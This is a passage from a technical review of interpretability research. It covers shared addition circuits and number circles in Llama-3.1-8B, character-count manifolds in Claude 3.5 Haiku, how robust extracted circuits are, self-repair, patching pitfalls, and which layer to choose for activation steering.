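so numbers that differ by $T$ share a position. These coordinates are known as Fourier features. The usual periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit a decimal number system. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain account of the study from the interpretability company where many of its authors work, gives 17 as an example. It is at position 1 on the period-2 circle, 2 on the period-5 circle, 7 on the period-10 circle and 17 on the period-100 circle.

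The period-100 circle alone could distinguish every number below 100, but 16 and 17 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a small error could confuse them. They are on opposite sides of the period-2 circle, which only separates odd numbers from even ones.

To add two numbers, the model can add their positions on each circle separately. For "six months after August", the positions are:

| Period | 6 | 8 | Their sum | Does 4 have the same position as 14? |
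|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | Yes |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 | No, it is on the opposite side |
| 50 | 6 | 8 | 14 | No, it is 72 degrees away |

The number 14 has positions 0, 4 and 4 on the three smallest circles. The numbers 4, 24 and 34 have the same positions, because all three circles repeat every ten. The model needs to distinguish 14 from these numbers, since 4 would make the answer April. The period-20 circle separates 14 from 4 but not from 34. The sums in the months task go up to 36, so the model would also need the period-50 circle or something equivalent.

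The paper's appendix is inconsistent about whether the model uses these larger circles for months. It lists periods of 20 and 50 among those the researchers adjusted to steer the model's answers to months questions, and says they chose periods that overlapped with the directions carrying the answer. But the caption to the overlap measurements says that only periods up to 10 overlapped significantly for months. The steering experiment doesn't resolve this, because the researchers adjusted all five circles at once and aimed only for sums from 1 to 12. Periods 20 and 50 are the natural explanation for how the model tells 14 from 4, but the evidence that it relies on them is incomplete.

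### Finding where the model adds

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), a more selective form of activation patching, to locate the addition. DAS looks for a few directions within an activation that carry one quantity, such as the month in the question, whereas ordinary patching replaces the whole activation.

The researcher first writes down what should happen if the model represents that quantity separately. Suppose that the original prompt asks for two months after April, and another asks for six months after October. Moving only the *month* from the second prompt into the first should change the answer to December, two months after October. DAS keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for a matrix $R$, with $k$ perpendicular columns of length 1, that makes swaps like this one work. If $h_o$ is the activation from the original prompt and $h_c$ the one from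 the other prompt, the patched activation is

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o).$$

Everything outside the $k$ directions keeps its original value. Feucht and colleagues ran the search at the last token position, before and after the MLP in every layer. For each task they used 3,584 pairs of prompts to find the directions and 512 others to test them, all of which the model normally answered correctly. At layer 18 of 32, or 56% relative depth, the swaps gave the predicted answer this often:

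| Task | Swapping the starting value, before the MLP | Swapping the offset, before the MLP | Swapping the answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The best subspaces had 8 directions for months and weekdays and 14 to 16 for the other tasks, out of 4,096 in the residual stream.

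A high score alone would be modest evidence, because the search looks for any directions that produce the desired output. The drop across the MLP is more convincing. The success rate for swapping the starting month falls by about 80 percentage points immediately after the MLP, even though the search had just as good a chance of finding suitable directions there. The MLP seems to replace the separate inputs with their sum. In ordinary addition, the two numbers are already harder to separate before the MLP, so some of the computation may happen earlier.

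Coarser patching showed that the offset reaches the last position at around layer 15. Patching the month at its own token stops working after layer 17, which suggests that an attention head in layer 18 copies the month to the last position just before the MLP combines it with the offset.

Feucht and colleagues then used probes to look for the circle of months. They found it at the month's own token throughout the model, but at the last position they couldn't reliably find a circle for the *answer* until layers 22 to 25 (69–78% depth), after the model had already combined the inputs. They searched only the five directions with the most variance, so a fainter circle could exist earlier. Still, the result is consistent with the model converting the sum back into a month after adding.

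### Moving sums between tasks

If Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to answer questions about months, it should be able to use the result of a plain sum in those questions. Feucht and colleagues took the part of the activation that carries the answer to a prompt such as "6+8=" and patched it into months questions, expecting the model to answer February. At layer 18, such patches produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three calendar and clock tasks. For months, they worked about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly.

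The opposite patch distinguishes more clearly between the two explanations. When the researchers patched "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. If it had rotated along the circle from August, it would have had only February's position, with no record of the total. Totals of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but patching them produced different numbers. The model gave the predicted total in more than 60% of cases, and the patch never made the name of a month more likely.

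These results are stronger evidence than the DAS scores because the researchers found each task's directions separately and did not train them to work across tasks.

The 60% includes cases where the answer was exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds in calendar questions because the totals are always small. The circles help explain the error, since all six periods divide 100 and 14 and 114 therefore have the same position on every circle. The model must use some other information to separate them in ordinary sums. If the patch carried only the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, it couldn't separate 14 from 4 either, and we would expect errors of 10 as well. The study reports a clear match with the full total apart from the extra 100, so the patch probably also carries information about the tens, which may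 or may not be on the period-20 and period-50 circles.

The model sometimes computes the correct sum but still gives the wrong month. For example, 20 months after October should give a total of 30, which corresponds to June. For months questions that the model got wrong, patching into an ordinary sum still revealed the right total 63% of the time, so the error in those cases is in converting the number to a month. Accuracy on the original questions falls from 100% for totals up to 12 to 68% in the next cycle of 12 and 31% in the one after that. Feucht and colleagues observed the conversion but did not work out how later layers perform it, such as how they turn 14 into February.

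Weekdays fit the explanation less well. To predict the results of patching, the researchers had to count Monday as 5, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They acknowledge that they don't understand how the model numbers the days. Choosing a numbering after seeing the results also gives the hypothesis more chances to fit them, so the results for months and hours are better evidence.

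### Steering the circles

Patching transfers everything in the chosen directions, including anything that isn't part of a circle. To test the circles alone, Feucht and colleagues trained probes for each period on ordinary addition only. They then used these probes at layer 18 to change a prompt's positions on the circles to those for a different total. Given "four months after March", for example, they could replace the positions for 7 with those for 6, and the model should answer June instead of July.

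On average, this moved the answers towards the intended ones in all four tasks. Probes trained on plain sums could therefore control answers about months, which is good evidence that the tasks share number representations. But the researchers had to make each circle ten times its natural size. Results also varied between prompts. The method worked for most targets when the original question was "seven months after January", but largely failed with "three months after January".

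Goodfire's steering experiments may not show how the model normally adds, because they made the circles many times larger than normal. Goodfire writes that "the proof is in the steering", but acknowledges in a footnote both the enlargement and that its explanation is incomplete. The patching experiments are more persuasive because they used activations at their natural size. The contrast between the two sets of experiments also suggests that the directions found by DAS contain something that later layers use and the probes miss. It may be another representation of the total, or the same circles in slightly different directions.

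### Twenty-eight neurons

The researchers looked for the neurons in the layer-18 MLP that write to the answer directions. They scored each neuron by how much of its output vector lay within those directions and set a threshold by eye. For ordinary addition, 28 neurons passed, about 0.2% of the MLP's neurons. The same threshold gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these were among the 28, except one for hours. A random set of 16 would share an average of 0.03 neurons with the 28.

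This is reuse in the strictest sense, and it holds for single neurons, whereas Li and Subramani found overlap in whole MLP blocks.

Feucht and colleagues tested the 28 neurons by switching them off, and then by switching off every *other* neuron in the same MLP:

| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 left on | The 28 switched off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, offsets 1–7 | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
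| Months, offsets 1–12 | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours, offsets 1–24 | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition, numbers 1–100 | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

Switching off these 28 neurons reduced accuracy much more than switching off the other 99.8% of the MLP, so the loss doesn't come simply from disturbing the layer. The neurons also mattered when the researchers reworded the questions.

Other components can also do part of the computation, since accuracy stayed well above chance without the 28 neurons. When only the 28 were left on, most of the new errors in addition involved two large numbers, so the threshold may have excluded some neurons with long periods.

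The neurons divide into groups by period. A period-5 neuron, for example, has a similar activation for totals of 4, 9 and 14, and writes to the period-5 circle. The groups write in perpendicular directions, so the model can compute with each circle without affecting the others.

Adding positions on a circle requires multiplication. If the two inputs are at angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the first coordinate of their sum is

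$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

Llama's MLP layers have a way to multiply. Each neuron reads the residual stream twice, through a "gate" vector $g$ and an "up" vector $u$, and writes its output along a third vector $d$:

$$\text{output} = \text{SiLU}(g^\top h)\,(u^\top h)\,d.$$

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. In 17 of the 28 neurons for the hours task, one vector responded mainly to the starting time and the other mainly to the offset. In one period-5 neuron, the gate responds when the hour is a multiple of five, and the up vector responds when the offset is one more than a multiple of five. For example, both respond to "six hours after 15:00".

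Several neurons combine to produce the answer. Each of the six period-5 neurons pushes the position in a fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the inputs, and together they push it roughly towards the correct remainder. The two period-2 neurons separate odd totals from even ones. When the researchers switched off only those two, probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity. This fits the idea that the small circles sharpen a less precise estimate.

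All of this evidence comes from one model answering addition questions. Feucht and colleagues did not test subtraction, such as "four months before July", or questions about the time between two dates. Other models also have number circles, but that doesn't mean they use them to add months.

### A curve that the model does compute with

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first appeared October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in fixed-width text, and finds that a visible shape is central to the calculation. Suppose that lines can have up to 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word doesn't fit once the space before it is counted, so the model should predict a line break. The model receives tokens without their character counts, so it has to keep count itself.

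The count lies on a manifold, here a smooth curve inside a larger space. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that they formed a twisting curve, with 95% of its variance in six dimensions. Several attention heads build the curve together. In the first layer, each important head's output lies almost along a straight line, and only their sum is curved. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate of the count.

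The model then compares the count with the width of earlier lines, which it represents on a similar curve. In the residual stream, the directions for an equal count and width are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. "Boundary heads" rotate the curves when they compute their queries and keys, so that a given count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. Such a head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A single head's output is similar with 5 and with 17 characters left, so the model combines several heads with different offsets to measure the remaining space more precisely.

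This method depends on the curve. If the count and the width each lay on a straight line, a head could only multiply the two values, and the product would keep growing instead of peaking where they matched. On a suitable curve, a rotation can shift every count by the same amount.

The interventions support this account. Replacing the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break. Removing those dimensions increased the prediction error substantially only where the next token was a line break. The characters "@@", which mark positions in listings of code changes, drew the attention of the counting heads and disrupted the predicted line break, even though the line's length was unchanged. Most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried had a much smaller effect. However, the evidence for the rotation comes mainly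 from the heads' weights, and the researchers point out that a set of ten discrete features describes the same count equally well.

Positions along the curve have clear meanings, since the ten features blend into one another to represent 150 different counts. On the weekday circle, by contrast, Gupta and colleagues found that weekdays in natural text form seven clusters with little in between. In Llama-3.1-8B, moving along the circle towards the next day barely affected the hour that the model predicted for a train's departure. Moving in a direction outside the circle, calculated from the difference between late and early times, shifted the prediction by one to two hours. The model does represent the time of day, but not in the gaps between weekdays on the circle.

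The two calculations also happen at different depths. Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters in its first two layers, has features for an approaching boundary at about a third of its depth, and combines the remaining space with the length of the next word by about 90% depth. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) examines a similar character-count curve at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, or 16% depth, as a possible training target. The same model performs addition at 56% depth. Counting can start as soon as the model receives the tokens, but addition can happen only after attention has brought the month and the offset together.

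A shape in the activations can exist for reasons unrelated to the calculation. Gupta and colleagues cite work showing that statistical regularities in text can produce similar geometry. For example, if neighbouring months tend to appear in similar contexts, a model could arrange them in a circle without using the circle to add. A probe's good fit can also be misleading. A linear probe predicts the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku with an $R^2$ of 0.985, even though the model's representation of the count does not lie on a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the task with probes and patching alone and made little progress, partly because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent separately. They needed an attribution graph to find out what to look for.

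Llama-3.1-8B computes with circles that represent numbers. The researchers found these circles by looking for periods of 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. The probes found no circle of months at the last position in layer 18, where the addition takes place, so a researcher would have had trouble changing the result by steering along one.

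## Does a circuit stay the same when the method or the data change?

Feucht and colleagues picked out the 28 addition neurons using a threshold they set by eye, and a stricter one would have given a shorter list. Every search for a circuit involves similar choices, such as which prompts to use, how to disable the rest of the model and how much loss of performance to accept. If small changes in these choices produce a very different circuit, comparing the circuits for two tasks can't by itself show whether the model reuses a mechanism.

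### How researchers score a circuit

Faithfulness measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour with everything outside it ablated. Completeness measures whether ablating only the circuit removes the behaviour. Minimality measures whether every part of the circuit is necessary.

There are several formulas for each. For the names task, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use

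$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{logit difference of the circuit}}{\text{logit difference of the full model}},$$

where the logit difference is the score of the correct name minus that of the wrong one. The ideal value is 1. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, instead use the KL divergence, which is zero when the circuit and the model give every token the same probability. They test completeness, which they call necessity, by ablating the circuit's connections and measuring the accuracy that remains. For minimality, they report the fraction of the model's connections that the circuit contains.

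Two different circuits can do equally well on all three. For example, a model might have an MLP layer M that looks up "Paris" at the position of "France". Heads H1 and H2 each copy the result to the last position, where a later layer L adds 4 to the logit of "Paris" if it receives the signal from either head. The six connections are France to M, M to H1, M to H2, H1 to L, H2 to L, and L to the output. One researcher keeps the route through H1 and another keeps the route through H2. Each circuit has four of the six connections and a faithfulness of 1, and ablating either one removes the answer because M no longer receives "France". Yet the circuits share only two connections. If the first researcher disabled H1 to stop the model from answering "Paris", the model would still give that answer because H2 also carries the signal.

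### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for different circuits that produce the same outputs, using a network small enough that they could test every circuit. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its outputs perfectly.

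They then listed the logic gates that each neuron could be computing, given its activations, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. These interpretations can describe different algorithms. For example, a network could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

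The count of 85 probably overstates the variety, because adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit produces one that is counted separately. Preferring the smallest circuit would remove these duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues report that this still left more than one explanation.

Widening a toy network's hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models have vastly more components and perform vastly more tasks than these networks, so it is hard to predict from toy models how many interpretations a typical language-model circuit has.

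Méloux and colleagues suggest two responses. Researchers could accept several explanations if they only need to predict or control the model. Otherwise, they could adopt stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states and to justify every component it leaves out. No one has yet shown that such criteria would leave only one explanation.

### The same task with rarer words

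Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five Pythia models. The main task was to copy from a random sequence, for example by predicting D after A B C D ... A B C. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training data, and added a control condition that drew on all four. They extracted 75 circuits, three for each model and condition, each from a fresh sample of words.

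The search method, ACDC, goes through the connections and removes each one whose ablation changes the output by less than a set amount. The table gives the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number found in at least one of them. The chance column gives the overlap we would expect between two random circuits of the same size.

| Model | Connections kept | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Overlap by chance | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
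|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 79.5% | 76.3% | 18% | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 58.9% | 55.7% | 7% | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 44.6% | 43.0% | 2% | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 47.8% | 46.5% | 5% | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 38.5% | 36.6% | 1% | 88% | 86% |

Changing the word frequency band changes the circuit only slightly more than repeating the extraction with new words from the same band. The circuits are also almost as accurate on other bands as on their own. This suggests that the model copies rare and common words by the same mechanism, though a researcher who compared only the circuits' connections might conclude otherwise.

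The one exception to these averages is in Pythia-1.4B, where circuits from the two rarer bands were right 92.1% of the time on the more common words, but circuits from the more common bands were right only 71.7% of the time on the rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger. Even so, a circuit extracted from common words can lack connections needed for rare ones.

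They also argue that the connections specific to one band help with every band. In Pythia-1.4B, adding these connections to the core that all five conditions share raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the circuit's own band and by 73 on the others. However, in all five models the gain on the circuit's own band equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit. The added set therefore seems to contain every connection outside the core, including those that several bands share, and we would expect those to help with other bands. The accuracies of the full circuits and the finding that connections present in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the gap in the four larger models are safer evidence.

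To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small transformers to follow two rules. A token at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In the six models where ablation confirmed that the rules used different components, circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for circuits for the same rule. The connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The tests might still miss a subtler difference.

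On a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject despite a distracting noun in between, the circuits again differed but mostly transferred between bands.

Changing the search method changed the circuits more than changing the words did. Circuits from EAP-IG, which estimates the importance of connections from gradients, overlapped with the ACDC circuits by only 28–60%. Li and Subramani compared two methods and found 23% agreement.

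The scoring method also affects a circuit's measured accuracy. Many studies select whole heads and keep all of their outgoing connections, even those the search did not select. In Pythia-1.4B, scoring the shared core this way raised its accuracy by 85 percentage points. A set of heads that seems to explain a behaviour may therefore depend on connections that nobody has examined.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting at least three circuits, keeping the connections that appear in most of them, and testing each circuit on every condition. This separates stable connections from accidental ones, but it can't show how many other routes the model has. It also takes a lot of compute, since the 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours in models that are tiny by current standards.

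### Ordinary sentences that break the names circuit

A circuit with a good average score may still fail on particular inputs. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the worst failures of the names circuit in GPT-2 Small. They paired 1,000 ordinary prompts with 1,000 others, ran the circuit on the first prompt of each pair, and set every connection outside the circuit to its value from the second. They measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's.

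In the worst case, the prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model's top prediction was "Tiffany", but the circuit's was "them". The divergence was 14.64, compared with an average of 5.15.

This test is harsher than the one researchers originally used, because the second prompt could mention a different object and place. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso kept those the same, the average fell to 0.59, so the mismatched prompts caused most of the average failure. The worst cases were still more than 15 standard deviations above the new average. The harsher test still seems fair, because the names circuit isn't supposed to depend on the object.

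They suspect that other parts of the model become active when the object is romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace. Six of the ten worst cases fit this idea, but four of those six use the same sentence about a kiss, paired with different second prompts. By contrast, the circuit for choosing a later year gave the same top answer as the model in all ten of its worst cases.

Nainani and colleagues tested the names circuit on prompts where it should fail. The circuit is supposed to find the repeated name and choose the other one. In one set of prompts, John and Mary appear together, a later clause describes Mary as happy, and the prompt ends with "John gave a drink to". Both names are repeated, so this rule can't determine the answer. GPT-2 Small still ranked "Mary" above "John" about 89% of the time, and the circuit on its own did even better than the full model, with a faithfulness of 1.285.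 When "Mary" occurred three times, faithfulness rose to 2.586.

A score above 1 is also a failure, because the circuit no longer behaves like the model. Here the test itself caused the high score. The circuit's heads for detecting repeated names receive input only from the second "John", because earlier researchers had found the other connections unimportant on the original prompts. The test ablates those connections, so the heads can detect only the wrong answer, "John". In the full model, they also receive information about "Mary", which makes the choice harder.

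Nainani and colleagues extracted new circuits for these prompts and found all of the original heads again, with 92% and 85% overlap in connections. Extracting a circuit again on varied prompts can therefore correct its list of connections, but not the explanation of what its heads do, since the same heads must be doing more than removing repeated names.

### Self-repair

Other heads can also make a component look less important than it is. Suppose a mover head adds 3 to the logit difference between the right and wrong names. When a researcher ablates it, backup heads in later layers make up 70% of the loss, the figure Heimersheim and Nanda cite. The logit difference falls by only 0.9, so the head looks less than a third as important as it normally is.

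This compensation, called self-repair or the Hydra effect, also causes problems for automated searches. Methods like ACDC test a connection by removing it and measuring the effect. If two routes can replace each other, the search may remove whichever it tests first, then keep the other because no replacement is left. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that small differences in the input words can determine which route is kept.

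Researchers can measure a head's direct effect by holding all later components at their original values, which would give 3 in the example. But this misses the head's effects through later components, which account for most of what inhibition heads do. Researchers can also ablate a head together with its possible backups, but GPT-2 Medium's 384 heads form 73,536 pairs, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical.

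The smaller number is sometimes more useful. If a researcher plans to disable the head in a deployed model, the backups will respond there too, so the intervention will achieve 0.9.

### Patching a dormant direction

Experiments can miss a real cause because of self-repair, and they can also suggest a false one when they patch only part of an activation. The calendar experiments used distributed alignment search (DAS) to choose which directions to swap between prompts. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over this method, in which Makelov and colleagues objected in 2023 that such a swap may activate a dormant pathway, one the model doesn't use on normal inputs.

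A made-up activation with two coordinates shows how this could happen. The first coordinate is 1 for France and −1 for Japan, but no later component reads it. The second is 0 for both countries, but a later component would promote "Paris" if it were positive. Now take the direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the two, and swap France's value along $v$ into the Japan prompt:

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\end{pmatrix} + v\,v^\top\left[\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

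The second coordinate is now 1, so the answer moves towards Paris. The researcher might conclude that the model reads the country from $v$, but on normal prompts neither coordinate affects the answer. A search that rewards changes in the output could easily select $v$.

In this example, copying the whole activation from the France prompt gives $(1, 0)$ and has no effect. A partial swap that works better than a full one is therefore a warning sign. Comparing the two swaps is most useful for single heads and MLP layers. In the residual stream, a full swap often changes the answer anyway, because it carries everything the model has computed so far at that position. A researcher can also check whether the swapped activation looks like one that normal prompts produce, but "normal" is hard to define in thousands of dimensions.

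Wu and colleagues defended DAS in 2024, partly on the grounds that its explanations still predict and control the model's behaviour. That is a good defence if the goal is control, since $v$ does change the answer, but it doesn't establish that the model normally works that way. A dormant pathway is less likely for the calendar results, because the researchers found directions separately for each task and sums still transferred between tasks.

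### What an attribution graph leaves out

Attribution graphs don't explain attention patterns, and they also depend on how well transcoders reproduce the model. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests this on GPT-2 Small with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several later MLP layers. The best version reached 59% token accuracy, which presumably means that it chose the same next token as the original model about three times in five. A graph for a single prompt adds the missing part back as error nodes, which make the total correct but leave any influence through them unexplained.

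Goodfire built the graph from the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier researchers had found neurons in this model that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it, whatever the starting year is. Several features in the graph worked for only a few starting years. In tests with other starting years, one contributed only when the year ended in 11, and another only between 06 and 14. One of the more influential features promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire suggests that choosing features from several prompts might exclude some of these unhelpful features.

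The narrow features may also be pieces of a single curve, like the ten features for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A graph shows them as separate nodes, so one operation on the curve can look like a set of special cases. Averaging the activations for each number and examining the shape the averages form can reveal the curve, as it did for the character counts, but the researcher first has to suspect that the features belong together.

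The size of attribution graphs is another obstacle. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, report that a typical graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma-2-2B has 600 to 5,000 features. They group features by how they respond to four or five related prompts, then test the groups without freezing attention patterns. On questions about state capitals, they suppressed the groups for one state and amplified those for another. After they adjusted the strength and choice of groups for each pair of states, the model gave the second state's capital for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs. With similar tuning, random features matched in number at each layer produced this result for only 0.7%.

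The groups are therefore much better than chance, although the success rate fell to 18.9% on questions about painters. However, some groups, such as "say Austin", directly promote the answer. Amplifying them could make the model answer "Austin" without going through "Texas", so a successful swap doesn't confirm the route in the graph. The eight groups in the Dallas graph also carried only 53% of the influence from input to output.

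### Testing a claim of reuse

A claim that two tasks reuse a circuit should first hold on new inputs, including fresh examples from the original template and examples with different words and sentence structures. Researchers should report the worst failures as well as the average result.

The overlap also needs a lower and an upper baseline. Random circuits and circuits for unrelated tasks show how much overlap to expect without any special relationship, and repeated extractions for a single task show how much is realistically possible. In Pythia-1.4B, the overlap is about 1% for random circuits and 38.5% for repeated extractions, so an overlap of 30% between two tasks would be close to the most that the method could find.

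Finally, the shared part should have the predicted effect in both tasks. A researcher can run each task with the other's circuit, or move an intermediate result from one task to the other and check for a specific answer. Merullo and colleagues compared the names and colours circuits with unrelated ones and repaired one task using knowledge of the other, but extracted only one circuit per task. The addition neurons come closer to passing all three tests. Feucht and colleagues checked them with reworded questions, found overlap far above chance, and moved sums into calendar questions with the predicted results, though only in Llama-3.1-8B.

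## Which layer should an intervention target?

Steering a model requires choosing a layer as well as a direction, and researchers usually choose a middle layer. In the first few layers, the model has barely combined the words into larger meanings, so a vector for an abstract concept has little to interact with. In the last few, little computation remains to turn the concept into different behaviour. Suppose someone wants a 32-layer model to review restaurants more warmly. A vector added at layer 31 can make "good" more likely than "bad" as the next word, but no later layers remain to determine which dish to praise.

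This argument depends on two assumptions, that the middle layers represent the concept best and that the best layer for reading a concept is also the best layer for changing it. Results from embedding benchmarks and probes support the first assumption for some tasks and models but not others. The second can be false even when the first is true.

### Reading a concept and changing it

Suppose layer 10 writes a "positive review" direction into the residual stream, and layer 15 is the last layer to read it. Unless a later layer erases the direction, a probe can detect it from layer 10 to the output. Steering works only if the researcher adds the vector before layer 15 reads the stream. It may work as early as layer 6, before the model has formed the concept, because the added vector stays in the stream until layer 15. A probe could therefore score highest at layer 25, where steering would do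 nothing.

Researchers first faced this problem when they tried to edit facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They gave a GPT model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original activation at one layer and position at a time and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered. Restoring middle-layer MLP outputs at the subject's last token had a strong effect. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs store such facts, and developed a method for changing a fact by editing the weights of one of these MLPs.

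The edits often succeeded, which seemed to confirm the location, but in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues found almost no relationship between how well edits worked at a layer and how large an effect tracing had there. Edits could succeed at layers where tracing had found little, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did. Even when they changed the editing task to resemble tracing more closely, the tracing results added little to the prediction.

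Tracing tests whether restoring a layer's normal contribution is enough to recover the answer, while editing tests whether a *new* contribution can override everything else in the stream. An MLP that normally contributes nothing to a fact could still override it, as long as later layers read what the MLP writes.

Those experiments used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are old and small. More recent tests of the same idea add vectors to activations instead of editing weights, and find a gap in only some cases. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) studied diffusion language models, which refine all positions of a text in parallel over many steps instead of writing from left to right. In one model, probes did best at layer 8, but steering worked best at layers 5 to 7. We would expect this if later components had already read the concept by layer 8. In another model there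 was no such gap.

In diffusion models, the timing of an intervention matters too. Zhou and colleagues tracked topic and sentiment features in MDLM, a model with 124 million parameters. The topic features completed half their growth after 2% of the steps, and the sentiment features only after 23%. Steering mainly while a feature was growing gave a better balance between control and text quality than steering equally at every step.

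In *TOPOSTEER*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) test more directly whether readability is a good guide. They steered five Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, towards six personality traits and similar behaviours. Each steering vector was the average difference between activations for answers that matched the behaviour and answers that didn't. They then measured the probability of the matching answer on new questions.

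One of their baselines chooses the layer where the two kinds of answer are easiest to tell apart along the steering direction, which is similar to choosing a layer with a probe. Averaged over the five models, the matching answer had a probability of 75.3% without steering, 76.5% with this choice of layer and 76.6% with a random layer, so choosing by separability did no better than choosing at random. The choice of layer can still matter a lot. When Nguyen and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B towards conscientiousness, layer 15 improved the result, early layers had little effect, and some other layers made it worse than no steering.

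### Gains in the middle and at both ends

Some steering results do favour the middle layers. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, tried to improve mathematical reasoning in Korean, Thai and Vietnamese, where models do worse than in English. They looked for sparse-autoencoder features that were prominent when the model solved a problem in English but not when it failed on the same problem in one of these languages, then strengthened those features while the model answered in that language. Of the five layers they tried in Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 (48% depth) worked best.

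At that layer, accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 49.2% to 52.4% in Korean, from 48.2% to 51.8% in Vietnamese and from 48.2% to 49.2% in Thai, compared with 56.9% in English. The test has 311 problems, so the Vietnamese gain is only 11 more correct answers. Strengthening random features instead raised Vietnamese accuracy slightly more, to 52.3%, but lowered accuracy in Korean and Thai. With effects this close to the controls, a different sample of problems could easily change which of the five layers ranks first.

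In another multilingual study, the largest gains came from steering near the two ends of the model. In *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, Wang and Koehn (2026) built a steering vector for each of nine languages from three features associated with that language, and added it at the last position of the prompt. They tested the vectors at each of Gemma-3-12B's 48 layers, using validation questions from XCOPA, a benchmark in which the model chooses the more plausible of two causes or effects. Layer 6 (13% depth) gave the largest gain, 13.9 percentage points, and layer 47 (98% depth) gave 13.4.

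The result at layer 47 looks like strong evidence against the argument for the middle, because this is the last layer. But the intervention there can't have improved the model's reasoning. After layer 47, the model only normalises the final vector $h$ and computes the scores for the answers "A" and "B". Let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the unembedding vectors for the two letters, and $G$ the fixed weights of the normalisation. Normalisation also divides by the size of the vector, but that affects both scores equally. With a steering vector $v$ of strength $\alpha$, the model therefore chooses A when

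$$(u_A-u_B)^\top G\,h + \alpha\,(u_A-u_B)^\top G\,v > 0.$$

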